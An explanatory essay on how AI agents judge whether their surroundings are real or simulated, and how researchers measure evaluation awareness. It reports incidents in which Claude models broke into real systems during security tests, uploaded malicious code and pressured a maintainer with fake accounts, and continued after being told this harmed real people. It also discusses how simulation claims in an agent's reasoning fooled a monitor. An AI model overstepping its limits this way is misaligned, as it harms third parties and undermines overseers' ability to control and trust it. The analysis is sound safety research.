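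For other actions, the answer doesn't depend on p. Reading a log is harmless on either kind of server. If the people who run the server always answer truthfully, asking them before the deletion is worth up to 0.99 points, because the agent can then go ahead in the 99% of cases where nothing is at stake.

### What such evidence can't settle

The calculation depends on the assumptions that "real" and "simulated" mean something definite to the agent, that the agent has a sensible starting probability, and that harm in a simulation counts for less. Philosophers have disputed all three.

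Hilary Putnam challenged doubt about the external world in *Reason, Truth, and History* (1981) by examining what the words used to express it mean. He imagined a brain in a vat that receives all its experiences from a computer. He argued that if this brain thought "I am a brain in a vat", the thought would be false, because a word refers only to things it has the right causal connection to. The brain's word "vat" is connected only to the vats in its computer-generated experience, and the brain isn't in one of those. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, it remains far from clear what this proves.

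Even if Putnam was right about a brain that has always been in a vat, his argument does little to rule out that a software agent is working in a simulation. If a language model's word "server" can refer to real servers through the indirect link that text provides, its sentence "this server is simulated" can be true when engineers connect the model to an imitation server.

The starting probability is the subject of Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive to become technologically mature, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and N the average number of such simulations that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

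f_sim = f_P · f_I · N / (f_P · f_I · N + 1)

If a tenth of civilisations survive, a hundredth of those want to run simulations, and each of these runs a million, the product is 1,000 and f_sim is about 99.9%. Since N could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach maturity, almost no mature civilisations want to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. He doesn't claim to know which.

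Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to get from f_sim to a belief. If a fraction x of all people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing you know bears on whether you are one of them, your probability of being simulated should be x. Similarly, he argues, if 30% of people carry a gene with no visible effects and you haven't been tested, you should think there is a 30% chance that you carry it. The software agent's starting value of 0.01 relies on the same principle, and that value stops being appropriate once the agent knows something that sets this session apart from the others.

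A software agent trying to tell whether it is in a test has a much better chance of finding informative evidence than a person trying to tell whether the world is a simulation. Bostrom (2025) writes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that physics experiments are unlikely to expose a simulation, because advanced simulators could fake the readings or edit the memory of anyone who noticed a fault. Reports of glitches are also weak evidence, since people would hallucinate and misremember in a real world too. The engineers who build test servers for software agents have no such powers, and they overlook things.

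Bostrom advises people who suspect that they are simulated to behave, to a first approximation, as they otherwise would. This is reasonable if the whole world is simulated, because a web service's customers are then simulated too and still lose their orders when it fails. It would be a mistake for an agent to use this argument to decide whether to delete a database. The agent needs to know whether this particular server has customers, which it could have even if the whole universe is a simulation.

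In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, not fictional ones, and that life in a virtual world can have roughly the same sort of value as life outside one. He accepts that a virtual car isn't a genuine car. In *The Virtual isn't Real*, Champagne (2024) objects that Chalmers relies on perfect, permanent simulations, and that defenders of such scenarios can answer almost any objection by imagining a better computer, whether or not anyone could build it.

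Chalmers and Champagne can agree on everything the computer does, so nobody could tell from its logs which of them is right. The answer hardly matters for an ordinary test server. Even if the server is a real digital object, it has no customers, so deleting its database doesn't hurt anyone.

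## Measuring whether an agent takes its surroundings for real

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an ideal agent should assign to a server being real. A language model doesn't display this probability, so researchers have to infer what it assumes from its reasoning, its answers to questions or its activations. Most of them have measured whether the model thinks somebody is testing it, which is slightly different.

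### Simulated surroundings and tests

A model with simulation awareness treats its surroundings as simulated, while one with evaluation awareness treats its situation as a test of its abilities or conduct. The two often occur together because most tests of agents take place in simulated environments, but either can occur alone.

An exam question can make a model suspect that it is being tested without making it suspect that its surroundings are simulated, since the question has no surroundings. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify sessions as tests or ordinary use. It recognised nearly all the sessions from AIME, a mathematics competition, as tests. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

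An agent can know that it is working in a simulation without suspecting a test. Suppose an engineer asks a software agent to try a database upgrade on a copy of the server before anyone touches the live one. The agent knows that the copy has no customers, but this is ordinary work and nobody is grading it. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) may describe an actual case. The model Grok 4.7 ran the life support of a simulated lunar base, and its early reasoning used words such as "simulation" in 54 of 72 episodes. Habdank only counted words, however, so the agent may also have suspected a test.

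An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that thinks only that the server is a copy may delete things freely.

### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

A model may suspect a test because the task is strange or because the environment looks fake. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the output of every command the tested model runs. Without guidance, that language model may invent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output, so the researchers built a version that copies the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

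They then compared three sets of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| The same kinds of task, run in the imitation | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Tests of whether a model sabotages safety research | High-stakes | Simulated |

Three Claude models saw pairs of transcripts and had to pick the one more likely to be a test. When both tasks were ordinary, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than guessing. The imitation environment therefore contained few cues these models could use. They were better at telling the sabotage tests from real sessions, and often explained their choice by how sensitive the situation was.

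Souly and colleagues point out that cues in the task may be unavoidable, because companies don't yet give models much of the work in which sabotage would be most dangerous. They argue that these cues do little harm if the same tasks also occur in deployment, since the model would be just as suspicious there. That is plausible, but checking it would require a fourth set of transcripts, from high-stakes tasks in a real environment, and the study doesn't include one.

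A strange task is also poor evidence about whether the surroundings are real, because someone can ask an agent to do something alarming on a live server.

### Reading the reasoning, asking the model and probing activations

The least intrusive measure is to search a model's reasoning and output for unprompted remarks about being in a test. In UK AISI's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 36.3% of cases with reasoning switched on, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. These counts include passing mentions that the situation might be a test, and the models often then reasoned confidently as if it were real. The measure also misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down or that researchers can't read. GPT-5 made no such remarks, but Souly and colleagues had no access to its reasoning.

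Researchers can instead ask the model directly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) put a finished session into a model's context and asked whether it came from a test. When Souly and colleagues used this method and their paired comparison, the early Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising tests in some settings, although it had mentioned them about half as often. The ranking of models by how well they recognise tests can therefore depend on the measure. Asking also introduces the idea of a test, so a correct answer shows that the model can tell a test from real use when asked, but not what it assumed while working.

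*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) treats a model's unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on its evaluation awareness, and its ability to tell tests from deployment as closer to an upper bound. The bounds can be very far apart. GPT-5.5 almost never remarked on being in a test, but when it compared Petri transcripts with real conversations, it rated the Petri transcript as more realistic only 1% of the time, compared with about 50% if it couldn't tell them apart. Having a copy of the tested model criticise each simulated message before the simulator used it raised the figure to 6% for GPT-5.5 and from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

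Even the upper bound may be unreliable. Ahlqvist and colleagues took 20 real transcripts from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older versions of ChatGPT, and 20 from researchers' sessions with Claude Code. A model comparing a Petri transcript with a WildChat conversation could have identified the Petri transcript by its subject, however realistic its environment was.

A probe trained on a model's activations to tell tests from ordinary sessions could reveal a suspicion the model never expresses in writing. But outsiders don't have access to the activations of most commercial models.

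A probe can also learn the wrong distinction. If all the tests are exam questions and all the ordinary sessions are casual chats, a probe that detects exam questions will separate them perfectly, but it will also flag a student's request for homework help as a test. GPT-5.2 made much the same error when it classified sessions in words. According to Williams and colleagues, the real conversations it misclassified as tests came largely from people with school assignments or people trying out the model. Matched transcripts like UK AISI's would be a fairer trial for a probe, since the same ordinary tasks appear in both the real and the simulated environment.

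As with Othello-GPT's board, only altering the activations can show whether the model uses what the probe finds. Abdelnabi and Salem do this by steering test awareness in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025).

### Suspicion while controlling a robot

In November 2026, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks where an ordinary instruction leads to harm. One task is for a robot to light a candle under a cotton curtain, and another is to mix a buffer from bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. In four single-turn settings, the model describes or plans what the robot should do. In two closed-loop settings, it issues one command at a time and sees the result, either as text or as camera images of a simulated arm.

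In early versions, the hazard came up at once and models often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless chores before the hazard. In the final version, a language model read whatever reasoning the tested models returned and found suspicion of a test in 19% of hazardous single-turn episodes and 6% of hazardous closed-loop ones. The models rarely remarked that the scene was simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic.

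Models were less suspicious when controlling the simulated arm than in the single-turn settings, even though the arm was visibly artificial. One possible reason is that a single prompt containing the scene, the records and the hazard looks like a test question, while a series of commands looks like work. Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the drop for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which wrote about 2,000 words per episode in the simulator and 800 to 1,400 in the single-turn settings.

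These percentages are a poor guide to models in general because DeepSeek produced 255 of the 397 suspicious episodes. Its rate was 61% in chats about an imagined robot, 9% in the text version of the closed loop and 29% in the simulator. Claude Fable 5.2 showed no suspicion in 603 episodes, but Alt had only summaries of its reasoning. The two GPT models returned reasoning in 179 of 1,280 episodes, with one case of suspicion. Low rates for these three models are therefore weak evidence that they took the task for real.

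Alt also found that DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, and warns that tests in simulation may underestimate how often robots will act unsafely in deployment. The mix of settings can explain most of this difference, because DeepSeek was most suspicious in chat, where it almost never gave an unsafe answer whether or not it suspected a test. If suspicion had made no difference within any of the six settings, the rates would still have been about 28% and 37%. The remaining difference is small and could easily be due to chance.

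Suspecting that its surroundings are simulated doesn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that "the environment is a simulated eval", guessed that it was meant to mix the chemicals, and poured the bleach into the acid.

### Tests made from real conversations

Researchers can reuse a real scenario instead of inventing a realistic one. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues described how OpenAI simulates the release of a new model. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply.

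The researchers used GPT-5.2 in three ways to check whether a model notices that it is being tested. They had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify sessions as tests or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the model.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional alignment evaluations |
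|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | at least 98.9% |
| Reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

In the simulated deployments, all three rates were within 2.6 times those for real conversations. In traditional alignment evaluations, the two kinds of unprompted reasoning were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common as in real use. The classification rate was only about 18 times as high, but it couldn't have been much higher, because it was 5.38% in real use, and 19 times that is already over 100%.

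This is strong evidence that real prompts remove most of the cues that GPT-5.2 relied on. But the model wrote only one new reply per conversation, mostly in ordinary chat, so a fake environment had little chance to become inconsistent. An agent that repairs a server may run hundreds of commands, and the output of each one has to be consistent with all the earlier output.

Williams and colleagues also tried to imitate such replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 invented the output of each command, and was then asked to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the simulator got access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past command outputs and read-only network services. Because the same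 model simulated the outputs and judged them, the result may not hold for a different judge.

The 5.38% in the first row of the table measures the opposite error, mistaking real use for a test. This error may do little harm in chat, but it is more dangerous for agents with tools. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites a UK AISI incident report in which agents on the real internet repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation.

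### Details that exposed a simulated habitat

In October 2026, Habdank published the lunar base experiment, in which an agent had to keep four crew members alive while messages from an attacker tried to persuade it to turn off their life support. The base runs on BioSim, a simulator that originated in research at NASA. In early trials, agents worked out that they were in a simulation, and Habdank corrected the details they had noticed:

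| What the agents noticed | Correction |
|---|---|
| All the equipment read zero on the first shift | The simulator runs for 24 hours before the agent starts |
| Sensor times counted up from zero | Sensors show calendar dates |
| The crew had placeholder names | The crew have the names of living astronauts |
| Two readings in one shift had the same time | Every command moves the clock forward slightly |
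| Sensor names and report formats matched BioSim's | Realistic equipment names replaced them |

One agent read files outside its workspace and found the attack labelled as test material, so Habdank also closed off those files. Most of these details concern time or names, which a simulator can get wrong even if its physics is perfect.

After the corrections, the agents stopped calling the base a simulation in their end-of-shift reports. In 672 episodes, they used words such as "simulation" in only three reports, and never to claim that the base was simulated. But such words did appear in their reasoning before the attack began: in 75% of episodes for Grok 4.7, 34% for GPT-6 Luna, 20% for GPT-6 Sol, 8% for Grok 4.6 and 3% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 and the Claude models returned no reasoning, so it is unknown whether they had noticed that the base was simulated.

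Habdank used the reports to decide which details to fix and whether the fixes had worked. That procedure removes the cues agents report, but it can't detect cues they notice and leave out. An agent's reasoning could mislead engineers in the same way if they adjusted a simulator until the word "simulation" no longer appeared in that reasoning.

An agent may also decide once whether its surroundings are real and not return to the question. In 52 of the 54 Grok 4.7 episodes that mentioned a simulation before the attack, the first mention came during the first shift, when the agent was inspecting the base. After the attack began, the share of episodes with a mention fell to 17%. Grok may have changed its mind, or it may have had no reason to repeat itself. The count can also be too high, because an agent may use the word "simulated" while thinking about a model of the equipment.

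Whether Grok 4.7 called the base a simulation also didn't predict what it would do. When its instructions described the attacker's messages as its own official assignment, it cut off life support in all six episodes, having mentioned a simulation beforehand in five. It also mentioned a simulation in five of six episodes when the instructions said the same messages came from a peer, but it never cut off life support. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent refused the attack without deciding whether the crew were real, reasoning that it didn't need to know because "the board reads the same either way".

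## Cases in which agents took real systems for simulated ones

The agents that called Habdank's lunar base a simulation were right. During security tests in 2026, however, several of Anthropic's Claude models mistook real organisations' systems for part of an exercise and broke into them.

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But an outside partner had misconfigured its test environment, so the models could reach the internet, and the prompts didn't list which systems were off limits. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents that the company had found by searching 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic's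 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth and examined the first three much more closely.

| Model | Evidence it had | What it concluded | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A live website with real users, whose owner had nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise | No, it went on until the site stopped responding |
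| Claude Mythos 5 | Genuine security certificates, real domains and defences against bots | The internet was simulated | No, it went on until time ran out |
| An internal research model | Genuine certificates, but also a missing public file store and replies that seemed too fast | The internet was a sealed replica | Yes, after it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines with no clear link to its task | The machines belonged to the exercise | No, it went on until it had used up its token budget |

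Only Mythos 5 and the research model took the internet for a simulation, while the two Opus models were wrong about whether they had permission. Anthropic paused Opus 4.7's session at various points and asked about the company. The model said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When asked who had authorised it, the model always conceded that nobody had.

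Anthropic also replayed parts of the session with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's site in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a domain record that showed the business was years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%, because the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

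The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. In its reasoning, it never described its surroundings as simulated, and only 1% of that reasoning mentioned that the machines might belong to an unrelated third party.

The research model tested more seriously whether its surroundings were real, using about 50,000 tokens to check whether the internet was real. It eventually decided to stop, which looked encouraging in July, when Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when Anthropic replayed the session from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

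### The year 2026 as a sign of simulation

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the session, it reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. Kumari reported in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that the model dismissed this concern partly because the systems displayed the year 2026. Anthropic confirmed that the model treated the date as proof that the environment was staged, and said that it also failed to recognise the certificate authorities, which were genuine.

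A model's training data end before its release, so a correct clock will always show a later date than the model is used to. Such a date therefore doesn't prove that a server is simulated. Most imitation servers also show the current date, so a correct date is almost as likely on an imitation server as on a real one. If some imitation servers show a wrong date, a correct one is slight evidence that the server is real, but a model can use this only if it has another way to find out the date.

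Later evidence didn't change the model's conclusion. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors. In one follow-up, Anthropic asked for the probability that the target was real, and the model answered 5%. Asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. In the earlier example of deleting a database, where the possible harm was 100 times the gain, even 1% would have been slightly too high to justify going ahead.

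### UK AISI replays its own incident

Mythos 5 also attacked real people during a test by UK AISI in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

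Mythos 5 also considered what year it was. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that it was probably "actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real" (GitHub is a website where programmers share code). It still treated the developers on the site as part of the test.

In August, UK AISI said it could not yet tell how far the agent had believed that it was in a fictional test, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, published the institute's follow-up in October. They used the context summary, which serves as an agent's working belief about its surroundings, to control what the model had apparently learned:

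1. They took the session up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and condensed it into a summary with the same process as in the original test.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas" for the real people.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated, for example, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the connection reached the live internet, or that the plan would affect real people.
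4. They resumed the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access invented the response to every command.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether the maintainer was within the scope of the test.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in every sample, where continuing includes preparing or attempting a harmful action as well as completing one. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

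Correcting a false note in the summary was therefore not enough to correct the behaviour. But the edited summary still listed further actions against the maintainer's project as next steps, so it gave the model contradictory guidance. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits on a task would normally appear in the system prompt or a user's message.

### Three explanations

In July, Anthropic said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, because the prompt described them that way. A model told that it has no internet access has reason to think a convincing website is probably an imitation. If this explanation is right, the model's beliefs and actions should both change as evidence against the prompt accumulates, and other models should respond similarly to the same prompt and evidence.

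Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, and found that stronger evidence of a real internet changed the model's stated beliefs but not its actions. The share of replays in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time. Given the same transcript, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always declined to take the next step, whereas Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. UK AISI's incident is also hard to explain this way, because the institute's published system prompt contains no claim that the internet is unavailable.

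Another of Anthropic's comparisons is weaker evidence against the July explanation than it appears. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the session's command outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the session described only about 1% that way. But the copies saw each output by itself, without the prompt stating that there was no internet access. A strong prior belief that the environment is simulated can justify treating a realistic page as part of the simulation, although the page's realism is not evidence for that belief.

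In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models had believed and proposed that their reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. If this explanation is right, the models' mistakes should favour whichever conclusion lets the work continue, and should become more common as the attack goes on. The models should also be more willing to stop if they have an acceptable way to do so.

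Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as evidence that the project was bait, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. In 12%, it cited the year 2026 as evidence. Some arguments were circular, such as the claim that the exercise must have a solution, so its designers must control the maintainer.

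The direction of these mistakes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments were therefore always more likely to favour "simulated". A fairer test would include matched cases in which the person was invented. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more and more often as its attack went on, which is stronger evidence. A language model reviewed the new command outputs from 25 of these runs and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in one.

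The research model's behaviour is also consistent with this. When Anthropic added instructions that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

The 16 clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. A gap between what a model says when asked and what guides its actions would explain this. If such a gap exists, a model could act without first deciding that its target is simulated, because it may not consider the question. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues studied, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11–57% of the runs where the model continued the attack.

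A recent instruction did affect Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed the reminder. This may help explain why a single unambiguous statement in the latest command output that a host was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, while UK AISI's clarifications in a long summary did not stop it.

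The question may have raised the possibility that the model was harming someone, so the gap doesn't show that the model knew this and went ahead anyway. Anthropic looked for unstated doubts in the model's activations and found a few signs that the model was less sure it was in a simulation than its writing suggested, but regards them as inconclusive.

The explanations are compatible. The false prompt plausibly explains why Mythos 5 first suspected a simulation in Anthropic's test, but not why it continued after admitting that the internet might be real. The evidence favours attributing that to some mixture of biased reasoning and a gap between the model's answers and its actions.

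Training may have contributed to the bias. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may lean towards assuming a simulation when unsure. It found no single cause. However, a version of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks that reward respecting limits, including some where the right response is to accept failure, showed less biased reasoning, averaging 2.8 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.1 for the released model.

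### Other models, and replays that a model can recognise

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in UK AISI's replays often continued the attack under conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on what the models are asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but at most a slight one in Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

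They also built 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model solving a security challenge could attack an unrelated party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. A low rate isn't always a sign of restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver anything, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task.

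Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain these arguments. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore have attacked less partly because they thought they were being observed.

Simulation awareness can also distort the results in the other direction, by making a model more likely to attack. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its command outputs were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore excluded Astra from their main analysis of the replayed incident. They kept it in the 100 scenarios, but its 32% attack rate there is hard to interpret. The attacks still exceeded the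 limits of its task, even if every target was invented.

This problem affects their findings about Mythos 5 less, because the model considered whether its command outputs were simulated in only 9% of the replays. The problem was greater in Anthropic's own simulated version of the task. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, but in every one of those runs the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

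An agent's mistaken claim that it is in a simulation can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model, on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when the agent's reasoning was removed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. They note that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.
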